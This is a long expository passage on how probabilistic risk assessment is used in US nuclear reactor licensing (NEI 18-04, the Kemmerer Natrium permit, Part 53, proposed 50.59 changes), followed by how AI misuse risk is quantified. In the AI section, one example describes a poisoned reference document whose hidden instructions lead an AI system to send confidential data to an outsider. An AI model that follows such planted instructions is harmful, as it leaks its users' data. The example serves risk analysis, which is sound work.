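As with Farmer's line, checking events one at a time doesn't limit their total risk, so the method adds three targets for the whole plant. Two are the 1986 quantitative health objectives. The third is that all events together should cause a dose above 0.1 rem at the site boundary no more than once a year. This is a weak constraint on accidents, since few plants would come close to one such release a year.

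### Crediting a passive cooling system

Take an invented reactor that loses its normal cooling once in ten years. Electric pumps then take over, and they fail one time in 100. If nothing else removes the heat, the fuel overheats and someone at the boundary receives 40 rem. The frequency is

0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻³ a year

This is a design-basis event, and the target dose at that frequency is 5 rem, so the event is eight times over.

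The designer now credits a passive system, in which air rises past the hot reactor vessel and carries heat away without pumps or electricity. Suppose it fails one time in 1,000. The single event becomes two:

| Event | Frequency per year | Dose | Target dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps fail, no credit for passive cooling | 10⁻³ | 40 rem | 5 rem |
| Pumps fail, passive cooling works | About 10⁻³ | About 0 | 5 rem |
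| Pumps and passive cooling both fail | 10⁻⁶ | 40 rem | About 480 rem |

The credit also changes how the equipment is classified. *SSC Safety Classification and Performance Requirements for Advanced Non-LWRs* (Redd, Fleming and Afzali, 2018) describes three classes. Safety-related equipment is what the designer selects to keep design-basis events within the target and to prevent rare, high-dose events from becoming more frequent. A middle class, "non-safety-related with special treatment", covers other equipment that matters to risk or defense in depth. Everything else needs no special treatment. This scheme replaces the old definition of "safety-related", which the RISC classes at existing plants leave unchanged.

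The air system needed no special treatment while the designer counted it as extra protection. It is now the only thing that keeps the 10⁻³ event within the target, so it becomes safety-related.

It also has to pass a deterministic test. For each design-basis event, the designer defines a design-basis accident in which only safety-related equipment works. Here the pumps get no credit, and the air system alone has to keep the dose below the regulatory limit of 25 rem under conservative assumptions. NEI asks for the 95th percentile of the calculated dose, not the mean, to meet that limit.

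Without the pumps, a failure of the air system would cause a 40-rem dose 0.1 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁴ times a year, which is more often than the target allows for that dose (about 4.8×10⁻⁵ times a year). The plant needs the pumps to stay within the target, so they go into the middle class and receive special treatment.

Even the event in which both systems fail counts as risk-significant. The threshold is 1 percent of the target frequency for a given dose, if that dose is above 0.0025 rem. This event's frequency of 10⁻⁶ is about 2 percent of its target, 4.8×10⁻⁵. Designers should apply the test to the 95th percentiles of both frequency and dose, which makes it stricter.

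### Events near a boundary

An event's mean frequency determines its category, but the mean may be very uncertain. If the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile crosses a category boundary, the designer has to evaluate the event in both categories.

Suppose the evidence for the air system is poor, and analysts put its mean failure probability at 0.03. Both systems then fail together 3×10⁻⁵ times a year. The target dose at that frequency is about 54 rem, so a 40-rem event passes. But if the frequency has a log-normal distribution with an error factor of 10, its 95th percentile is about 1.1×10⁻⁴, which is in the design-basis range. The target there is about 23 rem, so the event fails. The designer would need better evidence for the air system or another way to remove the heat. Uncertainty counts against a design more directly under this method than under Regulatory Guide 1.174, which compares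 means with its limits, at least when the design is near a boundary.

An event stays in the beyond-design-basis category as long as the 95th percentile of its estimated frequency is above 5×10⁻⁷ a year, or once in two million years. If the air system failed only once in 10,000 attempts, with the same error factor, the 95th percentile for losing both systems would be about 3.8×10⁻⁷ a year, and the event would drop out of the category. Nobody could verify a frequency that low from experience. The NRC tells applicants not to treat the cutoff as "hard-and-fast" and to look below it for cliff-edge effects, in which a small change in conditions makes an accident much worse.

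### Defense in depth without the single-failure test

A panel that the designer sets up reviews the result. Its members go through the events and ask whether the plant has several layers of protection:

1. preventing abnormal events,
2. returning the plant to normal,
3. performing the required safety functions,
4. retaining radioactive material, and
5. protecting the public.

Each event should have at least two independent features that guard against it, and protection should not depend entirely on any single feature or program. If one of the two features had no special treatment, the panel moves it into the middle safety class, even if its calculated importance is low. The panel also compares the means and 95th percentiles with the target and considers uncertainties that could not be quantified.

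Applicants who use the whole method don't have to apply the single-failure criterion. At the invented reactor, the designer assumes in the design-basis accident that the pumps are unavailable but doesn't also have to assume that, say, a damper in the air duct sticks. NRC staff accepted this because the PRA already examines combinations of failures over a wide range of frequencies, and because of the defense-in-depth review. Dropping the criterion is reasonable if the failure probabilities are accurate, but the criterion itself didn't depend on them.

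### Estimates for a reactor that has never run

A new design has no operating history, so designers estimate those probabilities from experience with earlier reactors, tests of fuel and materials, computer models checked against experiments, and a good deal of judgment. NEI warns them to be careful when using information from a different kind of reactor.

Estimates of releases depend on a mechanistic source term, a calculation of how radioactive material would leave the fuel and pass through each barrier in a particular accident. The Commission has accepted this approach since 1993, provided that the applicant has enough test data to understand how the fuel and reactor behave, models each path to the environment, and chooses events that cover severe accidents and the uncertainties of the design.

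A reliability figure is at first partly a commitment. In the approach of Redd and colleagues, the designer sets reliability requirements consistent with the PRA, and the future owner must achieve and monitor them. But the owner would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the hypothetical air system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts.

Ordinary tests may also miss conditions that disable both systems at once. If one in 100 pump failures came from a storm or fire that also blocked the air ducts, both systems would fail together about 1.1×10⁻⁵ times a year, 11 times the original estimate.

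When the NRC endorsed the method in 2020, it had not yet endorsed any standard for PRAs of reactors not cooled by water. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society published such a standard in 2021. The NRC endorsed it with exceptions in Regulatory Guide 1.247, which it issued for trial use in March 2022.

The two-year trial ended in May 2024. On August 20, 2026, the NRC reissued the guide with minimal changes for another trial, so that applicants could keep using it while the staff worked on the remaining technical issues. The staff believe the best way to resolve those issues is to test the guide on real applications. The new trial runs for three years after a comment period that closed on October 19. The NRC may still revise the guide, so the first applicants are helping to test the standard for the PRAs on which their own licenses depend.

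Relying on a PRA for licensing also affects later changes to the plant. Owners of existing plants use a standard set of criteria to decide which changes they may make without NRC approval. The NRC's draft *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2025) says these criteria may not readily apply to a plant whose licensing basis comes largely from a PRA, and proposes an alternative.

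### The first application: Kemmerer

In March 2024, the reactor developer TerraPower became the first company to apply for a power-reactor construction permit using the NEI 18-04 method. It applied to build Natrium, a 336-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor, at Kemmerer, Wyoming.

TerraPower used its PRA, supported by other hazard studies, to select the licensing-basis events, classify equipment and assess defense in depth. Its safety case does not rely on electricity or operators to shut the reactor down safely. TerraPower classified all the equipment on the side of the plant that stores heat and generates electricity as non-safety, because it does not expect faults there to affect the reactor.

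NRC staff finished a draft evaluation with open items by February 2025, according to the NRC's *Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1 Construction Permit Application Review Status* (2025). They completed the final version that November, well ahead of schedule, and concluded that TerraPower could build the plant in accordance with the regulations. The NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025) explains that a construction permit approves the safety of a design feature only if the applicant asks for that. TerraPower didn't ask, so the staff left such findings for the operating license.

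The NRC's independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also supported the permit, but their November 2025 *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* lists many matters to settle later.

TerraPower's analysis of an unplanned power increase assumes that only one control rod withdraws from the core, because an interlock prevents more from moving. But TerraPower had classified the interlock as non-safety, which meant it didn't have to meet the strictest requirements. The analysis therefore relied on lower-class equipment to leave out a worse accident, in which more than one rod withdraws. TerraPower said it would review the classification before applying for an operating license.

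The plant has two systems for removing heat after shutdown, and both can work passively, using the natural circulation of sodium and air. Their designs differ, but both need air to flow through long passages that an external event could block. The committee also asked TerraPower to validate its circulation models and demonstrate a reliable way to keep the passages open.

For events below the 5×10⁻⁷ cutoff, the committee found the application unclear about cliff-edge effects and about what result would be acceptable. TerraPower answered that it would evaluate any scenario with a frequency of at least 10⁻⁷ a year at 95 percent confidence, and any scenario with a dose above 1,000 rem, however rare. It had not yet found a scenario with a dose high enough to need this further evaluation. The dose test is valuable because it doesn't depend on a frequency estimate, but it works only for scenarios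 that somebody has thought of.

Some of the calculations also lacked any discussion of uncertainty or margin. For example, one of the design's main protections is that power should fall as the core heats up. The size of that effect depends on how the fuel rods bend, which is hard to calculate, and the committee wanted TerraPower to quantify the margin.

### Containment at Kemmerer

The most contentious credit is for functional containment, which replaces a traditional containment structure with a set of barriers that together hold in radioactive material. In 2018 the Commission approved a method for setting its performance criteria. Kemmerer is the first sodium-cooled reactor to use functional containment. Its inner boundary is safety-related, and further barriers around it provide backup. Compared with earlier sodium-cooled designs, the barriers may leak more, and some parts of the outer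 ones are non-safety.

Applicants have traditionally had to assume a major release from the core into the containment, generally from a substantial meltdown, however unlikely. NRC staff will now instead accept the doses from design-basis accidents chosen by the new method. The argument against this relaxation is that the barriers then only need to be good enough for accidents that the analysts identified and considered frequent enough to include, while a traditional containment also gives some protection against accidents they missed or considered too rare.

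In the disputed accident for sodium-cooled reactors, the core melts or shifts into a more reactive arrangement, causing a burst of power that could force sodium out of the vessel. Designers of earlier plants considered the consequences of such accidents, but TerraPower does not plan to consider them specifically, because it intends to show in its operating license application that these accidents are too unlikely to be credible.

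TerraPower replies that its design makes melting extremely unlikely, and that its metal fuel makes a violent burst of power unlikely even if melting occurs, especially compared with the oxide fuel in other sodium-cooled designs. The low pressure also helps, because little would drive radioactive material out of the plant. The committee found these arguments promising. It expected the design's other improvements to more than make up for the weaker containment, and thought TerraPower could probably justify the approach once the design was complete.

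The arguments from pressure and fuel behavior are stronger because engineers can test them in experiments. The claim that melting is too rare to consider relies on the kind of estimate that has the worst record. Sodium fires also remain a hazard despite the low pressure, since they can heat a room and raise its pressure. The committee asked for more detail on fire barriers and fire models, and called the heat exchanger between the sodium and the molten salt one of the least mature parts of the plant.

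### Where the project stands

The commissioners authorized the construction permit on March 4, 2026, which the NRC (2026) described as its first approval to build a commercial reactor in ten years. In September the lead contractor, Bechtel, left the project. TerraPower plans to rebid the engineering and construction contract (World Nuclear News, *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project*, 2026). The company says construction will continue and the plant will still enter service in 2031 (Bleizeffer, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*, 2026).

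TerraPower still has to answer the committee's questions to get an operating license, and much of the plant may be built by then. If the finished PRA shows that the interlock should be safety-related, TerraPower can probably upgrade it. Tightening the containment barriers at that stage would be far more expensive, and the NRC would have to decide how much weight to give an uncertain risk estimate when a nearly complete reactor's license depends on it.

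## Part 53 and the proposed rewrite of the older rules, 2019 to 2026

TerraPower applied under Part 50, which was written with water-cooled reactors in mind. Congress had already directed the NRC to write licensing rules for advanced reactors of any technology by the end of 2027, in the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which became law in January 2019. The resulting rule, Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026. Developers can use it or the older rules in Parts 50 and 52.

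Two months later, the NRC also proposed rewriting the older rules. One proposal would let an owner use a PRA to show that a change to the plant needs no NRC approval.

### From draft to final rule

NRC staff sent the commissioners a draft of Part 53 in March 2023, and the commissioners asked for major changes a year later. The NRC published the 211-page proposed rule in the Federal Register on October 31, 2024. It extended the comment period from 60 days to 120 and received 173 comments, according to *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), a letter from eleven state attorneys general about the later rewrite.

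One comment, the Breakthrough Institute's *Stakeholder Consensus on Proposed Part 53 Major Topics*, set out revisions that developers, laboratories, consultants and industry groups broadly agreed on. They considered the proposal an important step but wanted it to be clearer and more efficient to use.

The proposed rule was for "advanced reactors", as the 2019 law required. The final rule's title refers to "commercial nuclear plants", which the rule defines without regard to reactor type.

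### Two sets of safety criteria

Section 53.210 of the rule in force, eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), sets the criteria for design-basis accidents. It keeps Part 50's dose limit of 25 rem for someone at the edge of the area the owner controls. Designers must show by deterministic analysis that safety-related equipment can keep the dose below that limit.

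Section 53.220 covers all other licensing-basis events. For these, the applicant has to meet objectives for comprehensive risk metrics, which measure the risk from the whole plant. One such metric would be a neighbor's yearly chance of dying from any accident there.

Part 53 sorts these other events much as NEI 18-04 does, but its definitions contain no numerical frequencies. Anticipated sequences are expected to happen at least once in the plant's life. Unlikely sequences are "infrequent rather than rare", and very unlikely sequences are rare.

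The three equipment classes also resemble those in NEI 18-04. By definition, special treatment must ensure that equipment performs as reliably as the applicant's risk analysis assumed. If the designer of the air-cooled reactor described earlier assumes that the passive cooling system fails one time in 1,000, the owner has to maintain that reliability for as long as the plant relies on the system.

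Part 53 also defines defense in depth, which NRC staff had left without a formal definition in 2013, and Section 53.250 makes it a requirement. A plant must have at least two independent and redundant layers of defense, so that it never relies exclusively on one, "no matter how robust".

The requirement matters most when a PRA estimates a very low risk. Suppose the designer of the air-cooled reactor claims that passive cooling fails only once in a million attempts. The plant loses normal cooling once in ten years, so even without backup pumps the 40-rem accident would happen 10⁻⁷ times a year. NEI 18-04 normally excludes events that rare, so the designer could remove the pumps based on the numbers alone. Part 53 still requires a second layer, which is sensible because nobody could test the one-in-a-million claim.

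But the definition of a layer is broad. Its examples include emergency response, and it refers to operating procedures as well as the design. A developer could argue that one excellent cooling system and an evacuation plan are two layers, and NRC reviewers would have to decide whether that is enough.

Section 53.450 requires a PRA "or other systematic risk evaluations". The alternative could suit a very small reactor whose worst release would be harmless. Its designer could assume that every safety system fails and calculate the dose, without estimating how often that happens. But such an analysis gives no basis for crediting a system that works 999 times in 1,000, so a designer who wants partial credit still needs a PRA or something close to one.

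### Why the health objectives are not in the rule

The staff's 2023 draft made the two quantitative health objectives legal limits, at 5×10⁻⁷ a year for early death and 2×10⁻⁶ a year for death from cancer. The commissioners had them replaced in 2024 with metrics that applicants would propose. Applicants can still use the objectives as metrics, but the rule doesn't require them to.

There are good reasons to keep the objectives out of the rule. The commissioners adopted them in 1986 as goals, and the NRC has never required an individual plant to prove that it meets them. If the rule required that proof, an applicant would need a Level 3 PRA, and opponents of the plant could challenge each of the PRA's assumptions at a licensing hearing.

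The main problem with leaving them out is that the choice of metric can determine whether a plant passes. Suppose a small reactor could have one serious accident, with a frequency of 2×10⁻⁵ a year, and that the average person within a mile would have a 0.1 percent chance of early death if it happened. The individual risk is 2×10⁻⁸ a year, which is one twenty-fifth of the health objective. But if the metric is the frequency of large early releases, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ a year, the same plant fails because its frequency is twice the limit. An applicant will naturally propose the first metric, which may be the better choice for a small reactor, although it doesn't count contaminated land.

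The NRC is dealing with this through guidance. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), which describes acceptable ways to develop the metrics and objectives. The comment period closed on September 21. The final version would be Regulatory Guide 1.263.

The limit on total CDF at existing plants, 10⁻⁴ a year, is also only in guidance, so this is less of a break with past practice than it may seem. But existing plants must also meet the detailed requirements of Part 50. Part 53 has fewer detailed requirements, so more depends on the risk metrics, and the rule had been in force for almost four months before the NRC published even draft guidance on choosing them.

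### Sorting events by how they begin

The proposed rewrite of the older rules stems from Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, which directed the NRC to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds", where feasible, so that safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks". The NRC's main response is *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, proposed on July 1, 2026. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes the 553-page document as possibly the agency's most consequential licensing overhaul in a generation.

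Part 50's definition of safety-related equipment refers to "design basis events" without identifying them, so reviewers have mostly used the list in the *Standard Review Plan*. The NRC now proposes to define the term, and a draft guide, DG-1454, contains the numbers for the definition. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed both in its July 2026 letter, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*.

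| Category | Frequency of the initiating event, per reactor-year | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|---|
| Design-basis event | 10⁻⁴ or more | Show with traditional conservative methods that safety-related equipment can cope |
| Beyond-design-basis event | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ | Analyze it realistically, address the main uncertainties, and check defense in depth, margins and cliff-edge effects |
| Non-credible event | Below 10⁻⁶ | Nothing, unless another regulation requires it |

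In the middle category, the applicant could credit ordinary equipment that the initiating event doesn't damage. The existing rules would still apply to station blackout, and to accidents in which the control rods fail to shut the reactor down, regardless of frequency. The new definitions would be mandatory for applications filed at least 180 days after a final rule took effect, and optional for everyone else.

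Analysts would compare the upper 95 percent bound of each frequency with the thresholds, so weak evidence could put an event in a stricter category, much as it can under NEI 18-04.

The bigger difference from NEI 18-04 is that the thresholds apply to the initiating event, not the whole accident sequence. The NRC chose this because calculating sequence frequencies usually takes a full risk assessment or something similar, and it didn't want to add that burden to Part 50. The method is much easier to use, but it doesn't identify accidents that begin with a common fault and become serious through several failures. The Three Mile Island accident began with the loss of a pump. Under the draft guide, that loss would be a design-basis event, and the designer would analyze it by the traditional methods, which don't cover everything that went wrong there.

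The proposal therefore applies only half of the Reactor Safety Study's main lesson. It gives less weight to rare initiating events but does little about common ones that people or further failures make worse.

The advisory committee called the approach viable but had several objections. It suggested adding limits on consequences within each category, as NEI 18-04 does, because risk depends on consequences as well as frequency. It also pointed out that NEI 18-04 gives the same terms different meanings and cutoffs.

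The committee's most serious objection was to the draft guide's position that a plant that complies with Part 50 inherently has enough defense in depth. The committee agreed for large water-cooled reactors, because experience with those plants had led the NRC to add rules on blackouts and shutdown failures. A reactor with a different coolant and passive safety systems may have different weaknesses, so the committee wanted such designs assessed separately.

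### Alternatives to fixed limits

Many NRC rules contain fixed numerical limits, such as the 2,200-degree Fahrenheit limit on fuel cladding temperature in a loss-of-coolant accident. A company whose cladding tolerates more heat currently has to ask for an exemption. Under the proposed sections 50.220 and 52.220, it could propose its own risk-informed or performance-based criterion instead.

The NRC would still review the proposal, and the plant would still need adequate defense in depth and safety margins. A draft guide tells applicants to use a panel like the one for RISC classification and to consider the combined effect of all their alternatives. The advisory committee supports this part of the rewrite.

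The NRC considered revising the prescriptive limits one by one, but decided this would take too many resources and might have unintended consequences for operating plants. It would instead keep a record of approved alternatives so that later applicants could reuse them. This would save work, but a mistake in one approval could spread to other plants.

The attorneys general argue that routinely allowing alternatives to a rule amounts to repealing it without the public process that repeal requires. They want the NRC to limit alternatives to companies with good safety records and to publish every request and decision. Publication would take little effort and would help reviewers notice when an alternative had become normal practice.

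### Changing a plant without asking

The proposed revision of section 50.59 would extend PRA credit most directly. This section lets owners make minor changes to a plant without prior approval. The owner checks each change against a list of criteria and applies for a license amendment if it meets any of them. Two of the criteria are a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analyzed and a similar increase in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions.

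The NRC revised the list in 1999 because owners had applied the earlier criteria inconsistently. It decided not to let owners use PRA results in these evaluations, though it acknowledged that future rules and guidance might support doing so. The advisory committee attributes the decision to a lack of experience with risk assessment. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, then a year old, the NRC would consider a PRA submitted as part of an application, but an owner could not use one to show that no application was needed.

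The proposed section 50.59(e) would end that distinction for the two criteria above. The NRC and the advisory committee describe these conditions:

- The PRA must fully cover the proposed change, and the NRC must have accepted the model in an earlier application.
- The change must maintain defense in depth and safety margins.
- ΔCDF must be below 5×10⁻⁷ a year and ΔLERF below 5×10⁻⁸.
- The plant's total CDF must be below 10⁻⁴ and its total LERF below 10⁻⁵.

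All the other criteria in section 50.59 would still apply. The NRC staff would consider different metrics for reactors that aren't cooled by water.

These limits are stricter than those in Regulatory Guide 1.174. The limits on ΔCDF and ΔLERF are half the guide's thresholds for a "very small" increase, and the owner must also know the plant's total CDF and LERF, which the guide doesn't normally require for increases that small. The NRC argues that a change within these limits can reasonably count as minimal, and that PRA would supplement the deterministic licensing basis without replacing it.

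The meaning of "minimal" would change considerably, however. Recall the invented safety-related valve that fails once in 1,000 attempts and matters only after other failures that happen 2×10⁻⁵ times a year. Suppose the owner replaces it with one that fails once in 50. The new valve is 20 times as likely to malfunction, which is more than a minimal increase by any ordinary reading. But ΔCDF is

(0.02 − 0.001) × 2×10⁻⁵ = 3.8×10⁻⁷ a year

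This is below the limit, so the owner could make the change without asking for approval if it met the other conditions. The old test was based on the valve's reliability, while the new one is based on how much the valve matters to the plant's calculated risk. The new test is better if the PRA is right about the valve. If the PRA has missed an accident in which the plant depends on the valve, the old test would have caught the change and the new one would not.

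Owners could also make many such changes. A plant with a CDF of 3×10⁻⁵ could undergo about 140 increases of 5×10⁻⁷ before it reaches 10⁻⁴. Owners already tell the NRC about changes they make under section 50.59, but only afterward.

Requiring that the NRC has already accepted the PRA is useful but limited, because a model can be good enough for one request and unfit for another. Under the proposal, the owner would decide whether the model fully covers the change. The advisory committee raised the issues of PRA quality, the treatment of uncertainty, and updates made after the NRC accepted the model, but it also pointed to decades of experience with peer review.

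At Davis-Besse, the NRC's estimate of the risk from the seven-week delay was nearly eight times FirstEnergy's. Section 50.59 would not have covered that decision, but if a similar gap existed for a plant change, the NRC would calculate a risk of about 3×10⁻⁶ where the owner calculated 4×10⁻⁷. Under the proposal, the NRC would not do its own calculation before the change.

### Changing the methods of analysis

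A second change to section 50.59 concerns the computer models that engineers use to show that a plant is safe. At present an owner generally needs NRC approval to change a method described in the plant's safety analysis report, unless the new results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the new method for that purpose. In 1999 the NRC wanted to protect the margins built into the old methods, but it now argues that the approval requirement discourages owners from using more accurate ones.

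Under the proposal, an owner could set up a program for verification (checking that a model solves its equations correctly), validation (comparing its results with experiments) and uncertainty quantification. The NRC would approve the program for a particular method, and the owner could then change that method without further approval if the new version met the program's standards. The NRC describes this as a shift from evaluating each model to evaluating the process owners use to show that a model is credible. It cites Food and Drug Administration guidance as a precedent. It expects the greatest benefit for new reactors, which will collect much of their test data after they start running.

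This proposal could interact with the new use of PRA. Engineers use similar computer models to work out how much equipment a plant needs in an accident, and a PRA depends heavily on those results. In the earlier diesel-testing example, ΔCDF was 3.3×10⁻⁶ if one diesel was enough and 5.7×10⁻⁵ if the plant needed both. A more optimistic model could therefore make a later change look much safer.

### Savings and objections

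The NRC estimates that the whole package would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion, or $802 million at a 7 percent discount rate. Most of the package has nothing to do with PRA. The package's summary of costs and benefits gives no figure for any change in accident risk.

A rough calculation suggests that the omission could matter. Suppose each of 100 reactors eventually makes ten changes of the largest size that section 50.59(e) would allow. Each reactor's CDF would rise by 5×10⁻⁶, adding an average of one core-damaging accident across the fleet every 2,000 years. If such an accident costs $100 billion, the expected loss is $50 million a year, or $1 billion over 20 years. These invented figures are near the pessimistic end, since most changes would be smaller and most core damage would cost less, but the calculation also assumes that the owners' PRAs are right.

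NRC Chairman Ho Nieh says the rules have not kept up with new technology and the country's energy needs. In Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), he says the proposal removes "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". According to the proposal, NRC technical experts vetted the changes, many of which build on decades of earlier work.

The attorneys general asked the NRC to withdraw the proposal. Illinois, whose 11 reactors produce more than half of the state's electricity, says it supports modernization but not weaker oversight. The states' main complaint about risk classification is that it would let a company decide how much of a plant it can build before any public review. The NRC would require prior approval only for building equipment whose construction could affect an important safety function, and the applicant would decide which equipment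 that is, relying on its PRA if it uses NEI 18-04. The Kemmerer case gives their concern some support, since the advisory committee questioned TerraPower's classification of the control-rod interlock.

The states also oppose lighter quality assurance for copies of a plant that is already running. Under the proposal, owners could match their quality checks to each part's importance, and the NRC might no longer inspect suppliers. A 2022 inspector general's report found that three of four owners sampled did not track counterfeit parts in their programs for correcting defects. Counterfeits are a particular problem for PRA because one bad batch can disable several components that the analysis treats as independent. The advisory committee, by contrast, considered the new quality requirements adequate and suggested that the NRC might extend them to the first plant of a design.

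Even supporters of the rewrite worry about its speed. The attorneys general counted four related proposals within two weeks in July. The NRC allowed 45 days for comments on this proposal and refused every request for more time, telling the states it was "unable" to extend the period. The advisory committee supports the rewrite at a high level but warned that haste could produce contradictions and that removing prescriptive requirements could create new safety weaknesses. McGuire, writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, also asked the NRC to check for conflicts between the rules and to keep protections for health and the environment.

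The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticized a separate proposal on plant security. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*, Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, says the aim is simply to save owners money on guards and security programs.

### The agency's independence

Section 50.59(e) relies on the NRC's earlier judgment that a PRA is acceptable, so it matters whether the agency can reject a weak one under political pressure. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner and former chairman. Hanson said this was without cause and contrary to law and to the precedent for independent agencies. Another presidential order that year required White House review of rules from independent agencies, including the NRC. Executive Order 14300 also set deadlines for licensing decisions, and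 the overhaul is part of a push to approve new reactors within 18 months.

In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that narrows the advisory committee's reviews to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that Nieh said the change focuses the committee's expertise where it matters most and helps the NRC make timely decisions. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also supported the change.

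A first-of-a-kind plant such as Kemmerer would presumably still get a full review. The committee's role in reviewing later copies is less certain, and the effect will depend on who decides whether an issue is significant.

### What was final by December 2026

Part 53 is in force, and the NRC has already amended it. In October 2026 the agency finalized a rule for Parts 50 and 53 that lets applicants use analyses and test data from demonstration reactors run by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. This data could help with the shortage of operating data for new designs. Applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards between their reactor and the demonstration reactor that could affect safety. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes the rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under Executive Order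 14300.

The July proposal was not final as of early December 2026, although the order's 18-month deadline for the overhaul had passed in November. Nieh told Reuters in September that the work would continue well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). Until the NRC adopts section 50.59(e), an owner who wants to use a PRA to justify more than a minimal increase still has to apply.

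## How risk estimates for AI systems are made, 2025 and 2026

Much of a reactor PRA's credibility comes from parts that have been tested many times. Analysts can count how often diesel generators fail and combine the counts in an event tree. Developers train a modern AI system on data instead of assembling it from parts they understand, so nobody can list its components with a failure rate for each. Researchers who quantify AI risk have therefore based most of the calculation on factors outside the system. They estimate how often people will try to misuse it, how often they will succeed, and how much damage they will do.

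### Hazard lists and bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) stays closest to a traditional PRA. The assessor starts with a checklist of what the AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could harm. For each item, the assessor imagines it at its maximum while everything else stays the same, and asks what harm becomes possible. The assessor has to consider harm both from the system being too good at something and from its mistakes.

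The assessor then traces pathways from these characteristics to a harm, working forward and backward much as reactor analysts do with event trees and fault trees. In one example, an AI system can add outside documents to its store of reference material. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. The system later retrieves the document while answering a routine question, follows the instructions, and sends confidential data to an outsider.

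For the likelihood and severity of each pathway, the assessor picks a band that may span a factor of ten or more. Wisakanto and colleagues think point probabilities would be false precision for events with little or no history. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, summarize the likelihood formula as

probability of harm = chance that the capability exists × chance that someone misuses it, if it exists × chance that the misuse causes harm

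If the three bands are 0.1 to 1, 0.01 to 0.1, and 0.01 to 0.1, their product can be anywhere from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², a thousandfold range. That may be good enough to decide which hazards deserve attention first, but it is a poor basis for regulatory credit. The portable generator in the reactor example cut the blackout frequency fivefold, and an improvement of that size could leave an AI hazard in the same band.

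Wisakanto and colleagues accept this because they would rather cover many hazards roughly than a few precisely. They call the result "a mediocre answer to the right question".

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

Murray and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, chose fewer scenarios and finer numbers. Their basic equation for misuse resembles the one for the diesel generators:

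yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Murray and colleagues build an estimate in six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Split each scenario into the quantities in the equation, with a separate probability for every step of the attack.
3. Estimate all of them for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
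4. Match each quantity to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for AI systems.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by computer simulation.

The fifth step, which has no real counterpart in a reactor PRA, converts benchmark scores into probabilities. An expert looks at a benchmark task and assumes it is the hardest one the AI can reliably solve. The expert then estimates, for example, the chance that a criminal group with full access to that AI could write a certain kind of malware. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts discuss their answers and estimate again. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives the analyst a curve that assigns a probability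 to any benchmark score. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), tried the idea with a single cybersecurity benchmark.

The team also tested whether a reviewer would catch false estimates. It gave one cybersecurity expert twelve baseline probabilities, three of which it had deliberately falsified along with their justifications, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one person and only baseline estimates. Nobody can run the same test on estimates of AI's effect until somebody knows the right answers.

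### A ransomware scenario in numbers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and gives the full working for one of them. In that attack, a gang of about ten experienced criminals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in internet-facing software. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts the originals, and demands a ransom.

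To count the gangs, the team started with an assumed 200 ten-person groups. It kept the 40 percent that attack companies of this size, the 40 percent of those that both steal and encrypt data, and the 29 percent that get in through software flaws:

200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29 ≈ 9

They rounded this to 10, with a range from 1 to 40. The 29 percent comes from an industry survey, but the first 40 percent is an assumption and the second is the most usable of several conflicting figures.

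The team made three estimates of how many attempts a gang makes per year: 150 based on its working hours, 350 based on its past successes, and 400 based on the income it needs to stay together. They settled on 200. The two higher estimates assume that about one attempt in ten succeeds, but the finished model gives 6.4 percent. At that success rate, the estimate based on past successes would be nearly 550, above the team's own range of 75 to 500.

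An attempt succeeds only if every step does, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the steps. Experts estimate each probability assuming the previous step succeeded, which accounts for some of the dependence that early reactor analysts overlooked. The table compares the most likely values without AI and with the best AI of October 2025.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 |
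| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 |
| Getting in | 0.60 | 0.66 |
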